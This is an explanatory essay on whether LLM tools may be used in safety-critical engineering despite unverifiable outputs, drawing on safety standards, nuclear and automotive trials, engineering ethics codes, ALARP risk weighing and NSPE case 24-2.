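# Whether AI tools may be used in safety-critical engineering when their outputs must be verified

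## Where do AI tools enter safety-critical work, and what does it mean that their outputs cannot be fully verified?

Safety-critical engineering is the design and building of systems whose failure can kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. Examples include car brakes, aircraft flight controls, railway signals and the shutdown systems of chemical plants and nuclear reactors. Engineers in these fields now draft code, tests and safety documents with large language models (LLMs), which are AI models trained to predict text. Whether they may do so is disputed, mainly because nobody can fully verify the models' outputs. "Cannot be fully verified" can refer to several different problems, and whether the tools may be used depends largely on which one is meant.

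Verification is checking that a piece of work meets its requirement, the statement of what it must do. Validation is checking that the requirement is right for the system's use. *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from car software, in which a function must check that engine speed stays between 800 and 6,000 revolutions per minute and report an error if it does not. An engineer verifies the function by confirming that it compares the speed with those two numbers and reports the error correctly. Whether 800 is a sensible lower limit for an engine that has only just started to turn is a question of validation, and the code can meet the requirement even if that limit is wrong.

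### The usual steps and the standards

Most safety-critical projects follow broadly the same steps. Engineers begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways in which the system could cause harm. They turn the hazards into requirements, the requirements into a design, and the design into hardware and code, which they then test. They gather the results into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. A regulator or an independent assessor reviews the case and approves the system or sends it back. Mistakes in early steps carry through to later ones. If the analysts overlook a hazard, nobody writes a requirement or a test for it.

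Three standards govern much of this work.

- IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in industry generally.
- ISO 26262 adapts the same approach to road vehicles.
- DO-178C covers aircraft software.

Bucaioni, Cicchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Future Critical CPSs with Trustworthy GenAI Across the Lifecycle*, find a few common principles behind certification of this kind, including that a human answers for every engineering decision and that experts who took no part in the design check it. They think LLMs challenge both of these principles.

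### Tool or component

AI can enter safety-critical work as a tool or as a component. An AI tool helps engineers produce or check something but is not part of what they deliver. An AI component runs inside the finished product and affects what it does, such as a neural network that recognises pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. The two require different evidence. Engineers can inspect what a tool has produced before anyone depends on it, and ordinary code does not behave unpredictably just because an LLM wrote it. With a component, the model's own behaviour in service has to be safe.

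AI is common in the car industry, both as a design tool and as part of the product. The trade site Auto Connected Car, in *Software Defined Vehicles AI-Designed & Safety Standards Not Met & Rusty?* (2026), reported an industry survey in which 71 percent of manufacturers and suppliers used AI in product design and 45 percent built it into the product. The 45 percent figure counts both voice assistants and adaptive cruise control, so it is a poor measure of how often an AI component does safety-critical work.

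### Where engineers use LLMs today

Thomas and Wagner (2026) write in *Culture Clashes* that recent gains in capability have made it possible and attractive to use LLMs for almost all tasks in engineering complex and even safety-critical systems. Actual use looks more uneven.

AI tools most commonly enter safety-critical work through code and tests. RunSafe Security, a security vendor, surveyed developers of embedded software, which runs inside devices such as medical equipment and industrial controllers. *Report Details AI and Security Gaps for Embedded Software*, in Design & Development Today, reports that 80.5 percent of respondents use AI tools and 83.5 percent have put AI-generated code into production systems. More respondents have shipped such code than use the tools, which is odd, though some may have stopped using them. *From experiment to production, AI settles into embedded software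 development*, in Help Net Security, adds that about half describe their use as moderate and more than a quarter as extensive. These numbers are best treated as rough, because the vendor has a commercial interest and not every embedded device is safety-critical.

Smaller studies give a better idea of how engineers use these tools. For *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, Sun and Staron (2026) interviewed ten senior engineers and technical experts at four companies in communications, electronics, energy control and machinery. Participants described LLMs that write unit tests and compliance documents, and set-ups that feed compiler errors back to the model so it can correct its code. They did not treat the output as finished. One said that a developer "cannot just take the code, needs to rewrite it".

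Zinovyeva and colleagues ran a two-week pilot in which nine developers at AUMOVIO, a car-parts maker, used an LLM coding assistant on production projects. Four used it daily and four rarely. More developers named code checking as their most-used function than named writing or editing code, but only by one vote. The researchers did not record whether any generated code went into the product, so the pilot is evidence that automotive software developers use LLMs, but not that LLM-written code is in cars. They also warn against using closely related models to write and check code, since both may miss the same defect.

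Safety documentation is the other main area of use, particularly in the American nuclear industry. The U.S. Department of Energy announced in *Department of Energy Unleashes AI to Reduce Reactor Licensing Timelines* (March 2026) that an AI tool had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic reactor design into 208 pages of licensing documents in one day, work that usually takes a team four to six weeks. An expert then reviewed the result. The announcement praises its "quality, rigor, and depth", but Nuclear News reported in *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) that the reviewer compared it to a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first issue that engineers expect to correct.

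A month earlier, Idaho National Laboratory, the department's main nuclear laboratory, had published a more detailed trial. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, had an LLM-based tool draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts found many problems with the draft but estimated that starting from it would save about half the writing time, though nobody timed the work. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the same laboratory, similarly said in Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) that AI gets the writer perhaps 70 to 90 percent of the way, and that the expert has to examine the result and remains responsible for it.

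There is less evidence about the use of AI in design. Bill Gates, who founded the reactor company TerraPower, told Cowboy State Daily that the firm uses AI to check its plans and designs, but he did not describe the checks. The same article reports on a University of Wyoming project that uses an LLM more narrowly, to pass data between established simulation programs and catch common errors, while those programs do the physics calculations.

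Evidence of routine use is thinnest for hazard analysis and requirements. The *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (2025) lists research systems that produce hazard logs. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis et al., 2026) describes how LLMs could derive requirements from regulations and detect contradictions among them. For railways, *Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI in Model-Based Engineering of Railway Systems* (Flammini, Nocente et al., 2026) discusses translating plain-language requirements into formal ones that a machine can check. These are prototypes and proposals. Engineers may well be asking chatbots for lists of hazards without telling anyone, but there is no good count of how many do.

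Nuclear regulators and plant operators also have access to LLM tools. *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (FedScoop, 2026) reported that since August 2025, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have had an internal chatbot that answers from the agency's own documents. Most of the agency's other AI uses were still pilots, and officials describe the chatbot as an aid to experts. In August 2026, the software company Atomic Canyon (2026) announced that an assistant for searching technical guidance and records of past operating experience was available across the North American nuclear fleet.

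### Why LLM outputs cause a dispute

Older engineering tools make mistakes too, and compilers have bugs. But four properties of LLMs make their mistakes harder to manage.

The errors appear in fluent prose. In the Idaho trial, the design document limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second at the test pressure. The tool's draft gave 10,500, a figure that no source document supported. Elsewhere the draft included emergency cooling systems and boric acid control, which belong to other kinds of reactor. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. Two newer chatbots that the team compared with it gave the correct leak rate.

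Newer models do not remove the problem. Of the two, ChatGPT left out the reactor protection system altogether. Claude got full marks for its description of that system, although the description mentions a two-out-of-four vote and then three independent channels. The design documents may explain the mismatch, but Sinha Roy and colleagues do not comment on it, and a tired reader could easily miss it.

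An LLM's outputs also vary. It normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different text on different runs. Otten and colleagues note that small changes in a prompt's wording can also change the answer greatly. The Idaho team found that even settings with no engineering meaning affected the output. Their tool cuts source documents into pieces before passing them to the model. When neighbouring pieces did not overlap, the draft no longer reliably reached the cooling systems, and when they overlapped a great deal, it repeated itself. The team seems to have generated only one sample for most settings, so some of these differences may come from the random variation between runs.

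A third property is that an LLM has no specification of the correct output for each prompt, and training it to predict text does not produce one. Engineers can test a compiler against the definition of the programming language, which fixes what a correct translation is. Substitutes for such a specification are weak so far for LLMs. Sinha Roy and colleagues note that no objective standard exists for judging an AI's performance on nuclear safety documents, and Otten and colleagues find that most benchmarks do not match specific engineering tasks. This complicates tool qualification, in which a standard requires evidence before engineers may rely on a tool's output without checking it.

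Finally, safety-critical products last much longer than versions of AI models. The Idaho report is dated 27 February 2026, and its model was due for retirement on the government cloud service on 31 March, so the team's findings about that model were of practical use for about a month. An engineer at one company told Sun and Staron in an interview that it can archive a compiler from ten years ago, "but not the LLM". This is true of models that a vendor runs on its own servers and can alter or withdraw, but it seems too strong as a general statement, because a company can keep a copy of a model that its developer has published for download.

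### Three meanings of "cannot be fully verified"

The claim that an AI tool's outputs cannot be fully verified may mean that nobody can show the model to be reliable in general. Given the properties above, that is hard to deny at present. But this concerns the source of the work, and an unreliable model can still produce a calculation that anyone can redo. Anyone who argues for a ban because the model is unreliable therefore still has to show that engineers cannot check the output by other means.

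A different claim is that nobody can check a particular output for every case it will meet. Full verification, strictly defined, determines whether the output meets its requirement in every relevant case, and testing seldom achieves this. For example, a function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Trying them all at a billion tests per second would take about 585 years. Code that people write has the same problem, and mathematical proof can sometimes solve it by covering all the cases at once.

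Engineers often fall back on partial checks, which can mislead. Zinovyeva and colleagues scored 574 C functions with a pattern-based checker built on AUMOVIO's coding rules. The best LLM configuration averaged 1.22 coding violations per function, against 2.45 for production code written by AUMOVIO's engineers. The researchers reject the conclusion that the LLM code is safer. Their checker counts a violation whenever a function fails to test its inputs locally, even if another part of the program already guarantees that the inputs are sound. The LLMs insert such tests everywhere, so they could score well without producing safer code. The study did not test whether any function met its requirement.

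In the remaining sense, an output cannot be fully verified because the requirement it is checked against may be wrong or incomplete. The output can then pass every test, and even a proof, and the system can still hurt someone. This kind of validation failure is much older than AI, but LLMs make it more pressing when engineers use them for the early steps as well as the late ones. If an LLM drafts a hazard list and leaves out a hazard, that hazard will also be missing from the requirements that everyone later uses to check the code.

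### An example: the reactor shutdown

An invented but ordinary case helps to keep these problems apart. A chemical reactor holds a reaction that gives off heat. If the reaction runs too fast, the pressure rises and the vessel may burst. Three sensors measure the pressure, and a controller must shut the reactor down when at least two of them read above a set limit. The reason for voting is that a single faulty sensor can then neither stop the plant needlessly nor prevent a shutdown that the plant needs. If A, B and C each stand for "this sensor reads too high", the condition for shutdown is:

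(A and B) or (A and C) or (B and C)

An LLM drafts two things for the engineers responsible:

- (a) the code that reads the sensors, applies the vote and shuts the reactor down;
- (b) the list of hazards that the shutdown must cover, such as a failed cooling pump or an operator who adds an ingredient twice.

The LLM is an AI tool in both cases. Once the engineers have accepted the drafts, the controller runs ordinary code, and no model helps run the plant. For (a), the engineers can compare the code with a written requirement, at least for the vote, but for (b) they have no complete list of what can go wrong with the reactor.

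## Whose interests do engineering codes and safety standards protect, and in what order?

An engineer who accepts an LLM's list of hazards for a reactor saves the firm some of an analyst's time. If the list is incomplete, the people who work near the reactor bear the consequences. Whether the saving can justify the risk depends on how the firm's interest ranks against the workers' safety. Engineering bodies have published rankings, but these leave more room for interpretation than a word like "paramount" suggests.

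### What the codes put first

The best-known ranking comes from the code of the American National Society of Professional Engineers, last revised in 2019. Its first canon requires engineers to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public", and the word "paramount" places the public above the client. The duty to act for employers and clients as "faithful agents or trustees" is the fourth of six canons, but the code does not rank the second to sixth canons among themselves.

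More detailed rules apply when the two duties conflict. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement when life or property is in danger, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must notify the authorities and leave the project. The environment gets weaker protection, because the code only encourages engineers to follow the principles of sustainable development. NSPE's ethics board has since applied the first canon to engineers who use AI.

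The code of ethics of IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, uses the same "hold paramount" wording. In the same clause, members promise to protect privacy, strive for sustainable development and promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public or the environment. The code contains no general duty of loyalty to an employer.

The Association for Computing Machinery, or ACM (2018), requires computing professionals to make the public good "always the primary consideration", which covers much more than safety. But ACM describes its code as "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems" and expects members to judge how much each principle matters in a given case.

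The American Society of Civil Engineers went furthest towards a full ranking. ASCE (2020) announced that it had replaced its list of canons, in the first wholesale revision since 1974. Brock Barry, who chaired the committee, explained that canons can leave an engineer unable to tell which one takes precedence. ASCE's *Code of Ethics* now lists five groups in order of priority: society, the natural and built environment, the profession, clients and employers, and peers. Duties to the same group rank equally, except that protecting the public's health, safety and welfare comes before every other duty in the code.

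This ranking places workplace health and safety under duties to peers, the last group, so a very literal reader could put a client's interests above a colleague's safety on site. The committee is very unlikely to have meant that, and workers are presumably members of the public too.

British engineering guidance has recently moved in the other direction. The Engineering Council (2017) told engineers to "hold paramount the health and safety of others". In the February 2026 version of the *Statement of Ethical Principles* (Engineering Council and Royal Academy of Engineering, 2026), health and safety is "a leading priority", which leaves room for other priorities. The new statement describes its contents as principles for navigating trade-offs and "not rules". Under it, engineers should fully consider the risks of emerging technologies such as AI, but only "as far as is reasonably practicable",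 a phrase with a settled meaning in British law. The change from "paramount" to "a leading priority" may just be a drafting choice, but the new text as a whole is better suited to weighing interests against each other than to ranking them.

None of these codes allows a client's savings to come before public safety, but they differ on which other public interests they protect. The British wording covers health and safety, the American codes add "welfare", and the ACM code covers the public good as a whole. This matters for AI tools because faster and cheaper engineering can also benefit the public. If an LLM helps a town get its flood barrier two years sooner, the time saved is arguably a gain in public welfare and belongs at the top of the ranking. But if every saving counts as welfare, the canon no longer ranks anything. It seems more sensible to count only the part of a saving that reaches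 the public, not the part the firm keeps.

### How the standards define harm and safety

Safety standards start from a definition of harm. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for standards writers usually called Guide 51, defines harm as "injury or damage to the health of people", or damage to property or the environment. The previous edition's definition, which Electropedia's entry *harm* (2013) reproduces, began with "physical injury", so the current one is slightly wider. The current definition lists people, property and the environment without ranking them.

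Guide 51 defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. It defines safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable", and tolerable risk as risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The factors that can determine what is tolerable include cost effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable.

Engineering codes tell engineers to put safety before cost, but the standards already take cost into account when they define "safe". The two can be reconciled if cost is considered when society or a standards committee sets the tolerable level of risk, but not when a client later asks an engineer to exceed it. Guide 51 also calls for a review of that level when new technology or knowledge makes an improvement economically feasible, so a risk that was tolerable before a good checking tool existed may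 stop being tolerable once one is available.

### The German rules for automated cars

*Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017) sets out 20 rules for automated driving that are unusually explicit about whose interests come first, though they concern AI components, not AI tools. Germany's transport ministry appointed the commission that wrote them in 2016. A former constitutional court judge led it, and its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, car-company executives and a Catholic bishop.

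When a car cannot avoid an accident, protecting human life comes first. The car must, as far as is technically feasible, accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to a person. If no person is at risk, the commission would put protecting highly developed animals before preventing simple property damage.

The members had doubts about their rule because some property damage, such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid, could hurt people later. They adopted it anyway because a car cannot yet predict such consequences, and the simple rule should prevent the most harm in most cases. This is a practical argument for a strict priority, and it holds only while cars remain poor at predicting these consequences.

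The commission prohibits any distinction between people by age, gender, or physical or mental condition. It also prohibits setting victims off against each other, so a car may not sacrifice one person to save several. People who take no part in creating the risk must not be sacrificed for those who do. However, general programming that reduces the number of injuries may be justifiable if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. The commission compares this with vaccination, which lowers the risk for everyone but harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in imminent danger and the car can only affect how many of them die.

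The German parliament made some of the commission's rules binding in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act requires vehicles with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce damage. If the system cannot avoid harming one interest or another, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority. If it cannot avoid endangering one life or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics. The section does not include the commission's general ban on setting victims off against each other.

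The commission gave human life strict priority in emergencies, but it allowed risks to be weighed against benefits when deciding whether to license automated cars. It accepted unavoidable residual risks as long as the cars cause less harm overall than human drivers, and it wrote that no ethical rule "always places safety before freedom".

### Two ways to read a priority

On a strict reading, no gain to a lower interest can make up for a loss to a higher one. Philosophers call this a lexical ordering because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. An engineer comparing two designs this way picks the safer one, however small the difference, and considers cost only if they are equally safe.

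Taken literally, this rules out almost all engineering. A bridge can always have more steel, and a car limited to walking pace would kill fewer people. Two designs are hardly ever equally safe, so cost would almost never count. The safest choice would often be to build nothing, unless the alternative is also dangerous, as when people without a bridge cross the river in small boats.

A defender of strict priority can avoid this by applying the priority only when duties conflict. ASCE words its ranking this way, and NSPE's rule for overruled engineers applies when life or property is in danger. On this view, a client's budget or an employer's order does not excuse work that the engineer judges to be dangerous, but the canon does not settle how thick a girder should be. This is probably closest to how engineers use the codes, but it leaves open when work becomes dangerous, which is the difficult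 question for an AI output that nobody can fully check.

Another way is to set a threshold. Safety has strict priority until the risk is tolerable, and engineers may make ordinary trade-offs after that. For example, in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British workplace regulator, suggested that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Somebody has to choose these numbers, and what society can afford has some influence on the choice.

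Between the two limits, British law requires employers to weigh each risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, and to give safety more weight. They must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call a risk that meets this test "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test's meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which arose after part of an underground roadway collapsed and killed a miner. Lord Justice Asquith held that the mine's owner must compare the risk with the sacrifice in money, time or trouble, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. An employer must therefore pay for some precautions that cost more than their benefit is worth.

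HSE has no fixed figure for how far a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before the measure can be rejected. Its guidance mentions factors proposed at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station: up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is.

### An extra check on the hazard list

Suppose that the reactor's operator uses an LLM to draft the hazard list and updates it whenever the plant changes. For £20,000 a year, an analyst could draw up a second list each time without seeing the LLM's. Five people work each shift, and a burst vessel would kill all of them. The operator estimates that hazards missing from the LLM's list would cause one burst in 1,000 years, and that the second list would prevent four out of five such bursts. The number of deaths that the check prevents each year is then:

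0.001 × 5 × 0.8 = 0.004

To compare this with £20,000, the operator needs a value for preventing one death. Economists derive such values from what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk, so the figure is not the price of any particular person's life. HSE used about £1 million in 2001. Prices have nearly doubled since, so £2 million is a reasonable round number for this example, though it is not HSE's official current figure. The check is then worth £8,000 a year (0.004 × £2 million) and costs 2.5 times as much.

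The check would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a cost is grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator has to pay for the check. On the strict reading, the operator has to pay for it too, and also for a third and a fourth list, as long as each catches something.

The least certain number is the chance of a burst. These are the results if the estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction and each worker is on shift a quarter of the time:

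| Chance of a burst per year | Each worker's risk of death per year | Deaths prevented per year | Value of the check per year | Cost divided by value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 | 0.04 | £80,000 | 0.25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.004 | £8,000 | 2.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | 0.0004 | £800 | 25 |

In the first case, the workers' risk is above HSE's limit and the operator must reduce it almost regardless of cost. In the last case, the operator could reasonably skip the check. The test works only if the operator knows roughly which row applies. This is hard to know for an LLM's hazard list, because nobody has a complete list to compare it with or long experience of one model version. An operator who can't tell would be wise to assume the worse case and pay for the check.

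The result also depends on which harms are counted. If the burst would also destroy £10 million of equipment, the check saves another £8,000 a year on average, and the ratio of its cost to its value falls to 1.25. Counting only deaths leaves out two of the three interests in Guide 51.

### What the two readings mean for AI tools

Some AI tools mainly save time or money, as the U.S. Department of Energy claimed for its reactor licensing documents. The strict reading permits such a tool if the public is no worse off once engineers have checked and corrected the output. The comparison should be with how people do the work now, including their mistakes. If a tool saves writing time, as the analysts in the Idaho trial expected, an employer could make the document safer by using those hours for checking, but this argument doesn't apply if the employer cuts the hours.

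Under the weighing, the employer's saving can count in favour of using the tool. Suppose that a tool adds 0.004 expected deaths a year even after the usual checks, a loss worth £8,000 on the same figures. The precaution is to do without the tool, and the sacrifice is the saving the employer gives up. With a factor of 3, a saving of less than £24,000 a year cannot justify the tool, and with a factor of 10 the threshold is £80,000. Many engineering teams could save more than that. The two readings therefore lead to different decisions in practice about a tool that makes the work much cheaper and very slightly less safe. However, the weighing helps the employer only if someone can show that the added risk is small.

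Both readings support using a tool that reduces harmful errors. On the strict reading, an employer could not refuse it merely because it is expensive, and on the weighing, the employer would need to show that the expense is grossly disproportionate. The German commission similarly thought that automated collision prevention in cars might be ethically required if it can reduce harm. The dispute is then about whether a given tool reduces harm, and counting errors will not settle that, as the comparison of coding violations at AUMOVIO showed. ISO/IEC also warn against a measure that reduces one risk but creates another, intolerable one. An example would be a tool that corrects ten small mistakes in a hazard list but deletes one serious hazard from it.

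The tool may also shift risk from some people to others. Suppose it finds more of the hazards to plant workers than human analysts do, but misses more of the hazards to people who live nearby. Total expected deaths could fall while the neighbours' risk rises. If only the total counts, the weighing can justify using the tool. The reasoning of BMVI's commission suggests the tool should not be used on these terms, because the commission accepts a general reduction in risk only if everyone benefits equally, and the neighbours have no part in creating the danger. The commission was writing about cars, so applying its argument here stretches it somewhat. The "hold paramount" canon does not settle the question, since both groups belong to the public.

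How a firm controls the tool's errors also matters. Guide 51 ranks protective measures for products. Safe design comes first, then guards and protective devices, and information for users comes last because people may not follow instructions. By analogy, a notice telling engineers to check the LLM's output is the weakest kind of protection, while a program that automatically rejects code that breaks the two-out-of-three voting requirement is closer to a guard.

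## What do professional bodies require of engineers who use AI?

Professional bodies mostly let engineers use AI tools but hold a named engineer responsible for the results. In the United States and Canada, this responsibility has legal force because many engineering documents need a licensed engineer's seal, and a licensing board can suspend the licence of someone who seals work improperly. Professional bodies disagree about how closely the engineer must control the AI's work before sealing it, and about whether the client has to know that AI was used.

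### The groundwater case

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* covers both issues in one example. It is Case 24-2 of the society's Board of Ethical Review, which applies the NSPE code to real or hypothetical situations and publishes its opinions as guidance.

Engineer A, an environmental engineer, takes on two jobs for Client W. The first is a report on a chemical that has recently become a concern as a contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data from a site Engineer A has observed for over a year. The second is to prepare plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A has strong technical skills but is a less confident writer, and the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired.

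For the report, Engineer A enters the client's information into an open-source AI program and gets a first draft after a few refining prompts. Engineer A then checks the draft thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, running the phrasing through a search engine to make sure it isn't copied, and rewording some passages. For the plans, Engineer A uses an unfamiliar AI drafting tool that is new to the market, gives the output a cursory review and adjusts some elements to suit the site. Engineer A does not tell the client about either tool.

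Client W remarks that the report reads as if two authors wrote it, but is otherwise satisfied. The plans are much worse, because some dimensions do not line up and key safety features required by local regulations are missing. The engineer misses these faults, but the client notices them and sends the plans back.

The board considered whether Engineer A's use of AI was ethical for the report and for the plans, and whether Engineer A had to disclose it.

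The board found the work on the report partly ethical. Engineer A knew the subject and checked the draft much as one would check an intern's, and so kept the document under his or her "direction and control", as the code requires. Using AI to help with writing was not in itself deceptive. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission, which the board considered equivalent to putting it in the public domain, and had left out technical citations that the report needed. An engineer can run an open-source model on an office computer without sending the data to anyone, so the board presumably had a public website in mind when it objected to the upload.

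The board decided that using AI to draft the plans was "not unethical per se", but that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to keep "responsible charge" of the tool and its output. It accepted that the engineer was competent but thought he or she was working in a compromised manner without the mentor. It held that AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people, and that the missing safety features showed that this work had not received it.

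The board concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI unless their contract required it. It still advised engineers to consider telling clients when AI plays a significant role.

### The older cases behind it

The board had already considered computer-aided design in 1990, when NSPE's Case 90-6, *Use Of Cadd System*, asked whether engineers could seal drawings that they or their staff had made with design software. The board allowed it as long as the engineer "checked and reviewed" the plans "in some detail". It warned that people could use such software as a "crutch". It also described a risk that is also relevant to LLMs, that an engineer might be tempted to adopt a solution that he or she neither prepared nor fully understands because the system has worked well before.

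Case 90-6 also relaxed an earlier ruling. In Case 86-2, the chief engineer of a large firm had sealed plans prepared by his staff. He helped set the concept and design requirements and answered technical questions, but the firm had too many projects for him to check each design in detail. The board found this unethical, reading "direction and control" so strictly that an engineer would apparently have had to do all the work personally. Many engineers objected that this did not match normal practice. In 1990 the board agreed that a reasonably detailed review was enough, because the code must not impose "an impossible or idealistic standard" and should reflect prevailing practice. NSPE repeated this reasoning in a later opinion on sealing drawings.

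A standard that follows prevailing practice could become a problem with AI. If most engineers start to skim AI drafts because the drafts are usually good, an engineer in trouble could argue that skimming is now normal. Case 24-2 gives that argument little support, since it requires AI output to be checked at least as closely as human work. But the chief engineer in Case 86-2 also had a practical excuse, the volume of work, which AI tools will increase.

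The other precedent, NSPE's *Use of CD-ROM for Highway Design* (Case 98-3, 1998), concerns competence. A chemical engineer with no experience of designing facilities receives an advertisement for a CD-ROM that promises to make any construction project as easy as clicking a mouse, even for someone who has never designed a highway. He orders it and starts to offer design services. The board found this unethical and compared the CD-ROM with a mail-order diploma, because the engineer was in effect certifying his own competence by buying a product. It added that technology must never replace engineering judgement.

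The board distinguished the two cases because Engineer A was working in a familiar field. Case 98-3 is a better guide for an engineer who asks an LLM for a hazard analysis in an unfamiliar industry. That engineer may be unable to tell a good list of hazards from a bad one, however long the review takes.

### Is a check afterwards enough?

The model law of the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), the association of US licensing boards, defines responsible charge as the direct control and personal supervision of engineering work. NSPE's *Responsible Charge* is stricter. It requires the engineer to be active in the work "from conception to completion" and to make the engineering decisions personally or through people they supervise. An engineer who takes no part in the design and only reviews documents after someone else has prepared them is not in responsible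 charge.

The board quoted this definition in Case 24-2 and then compared AI with an engineering intern. It said the engineer should outline guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the output, understand it, and accept it only when it meets the engineer's own standards and those of the profession. The comparison suggests that good instructions and a careful check are enough, but the definition requires the engineer to be involved throughout.

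The two can be compatible if the engineer makes the important decisions before using the tool. In the reactor example, the engineer could decide on the two-out-of-three vote, the pressure limit and what the controller does when a sensor fails, then have the LLM implement these decisions in code. That looks like responsible charge. If the engineer instead asked for "a safe shutdown system" and reviewed whatever the LLM produced, the engineer would have left all three decisions to the LLM, and even a careful review would come too late to satisfy the definition.

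However, the board in effect decided both questions about Engineer A by the review after preparation, although the definition treats such a review as insufficient on its own. In both jobs, the engineer supplied the client's information and let a tool produce the first version. The engineer also refined the report with a few prompts, but the board relied mainly on the difference in the checks afterwards. It found that the report stayed under the engineer's direction and control because the check was thorough, and that the plans did not because the check was cursory.

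One could reasonably defend the result by arguing that a thorough check may be enough for a factual report but not for a design. Much of a report on a contaminant collects known facts, and Engineer A already knew the site. Plans contain engineering decisions, such as dimensions and safety features, and here the tool made many of them. The board said that the plans raised greater ethical concerns, but the reason it gave was insufficient review, so an engineer could fairly conclude that a better check would have resolved those concerns.

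The comparison with an intern also has limits. A supervisor can ask an intern why a valve is missing, and the intern will probably remember the answer on the next project. An LLM will also give reasons when asked, but they may not match how it produced the output. More importantly, a supervisor learns what a particular intern is good at, which is harder with a model that answers the same prompt differently on different days and that the supplier may replace within a year.

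### Does the client have to know?

The board's discussion and conclusion are inconsistent on disclosure. In the discussion, the board cited an earlier case, 83-3, on acknowledging other people's significant contributions. It reasoned that AI had "fundamentally shaped" both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the code's rule that engineers "shall" give credit for engineering work. In its conclusion, however, the board compared AI with any other design software and found no duty to disclose it.

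A mandatory rule on credit cannot both warrant disclosure and leave it optional, so reading the discussion as good practice and the conclusion as the minimum does not reconcile them. The board seems to have treated AI as a contributor in one and as software in the other. Early in the opinion, it asked whether AI is a new tool in the engineer's toolbox "or is it something more", but it never fully answered the question.

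The rule on credit is a weak basis for disclosure because it exists to be fair to people whose work others use, and an LLM has no reputation to protect. A better reason to tell clients that an LLM drafted the plans is that they can then pay for an independent review, or at least look harder for missing parts. Client W found the missing safety features without being warned, but many clients hire an engineer because they could not find such omissions themselves.

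The *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026) from PEGNL, the engineering licensing body for Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, goes further. It requires engineers to disclose AI use that materially affects their work or decisions. They must also tell clients when AI influences a project's outcome, timing or cost, so that the client can give informed consent. Engineer A would have broken the disclosure rule twice. An engineer who used an LLM to draft a hazard list would clearly have to disclose it, but one who used it only to correct a report's grammar probably would not.

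### What the licensing boards ask for

Regulators and societies agree on a minimum standard for engineers who use AI. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a software tool that Texas law does not ban. Under the opinion, engineers should review AI outputs for completeness and accuracy, use AI only for work in which they are already competent, and protect clients' data. The board decided its existing rules were adequate. Florida Administrative Code's *Use of Computer Software and Hardware* (1993) already made engineers responsible for the results of any software they use.

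Bodies elsewhere take a similar position. APEGA, the regulator in Alberta, reminds engineers in its *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that their existing ethical and professional obligations still apply. In its *Advice Note on AI* (2026), Engineers Europe holds the engineer responsible for the final decision and expects AI-assisted work to meet the same safety standards as any other work. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in July 2024 that AI can assist engineers but cannot replace their judgement, according to *Engineering Ethics in the Age of AI* by the training company PDH-Pro.

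The agreement extends beyond regulators. For *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of an American association of engineering firms, interviewed 21 people, including company leaders, public clients, insurers, lawyers, AI vendors and licensing officials. All the groups said that engineers remain responsible for the work they deliver. The sample is too small to measure opinion across the profession, but nobody in these groups seems to want to move the responsibility to the software.

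Making someone responsible gives them a reason to check, but it does not tell them how to check or what to do when a check is inconclusive. Raybon (2025), the executive director of Florida's engineering board, raised this difficulty in *Regulation in the AI Era*, asking whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something that an algorithm produced. She noted that the state's rules were not designed for such tools and advised engineers to use the tools carefully.

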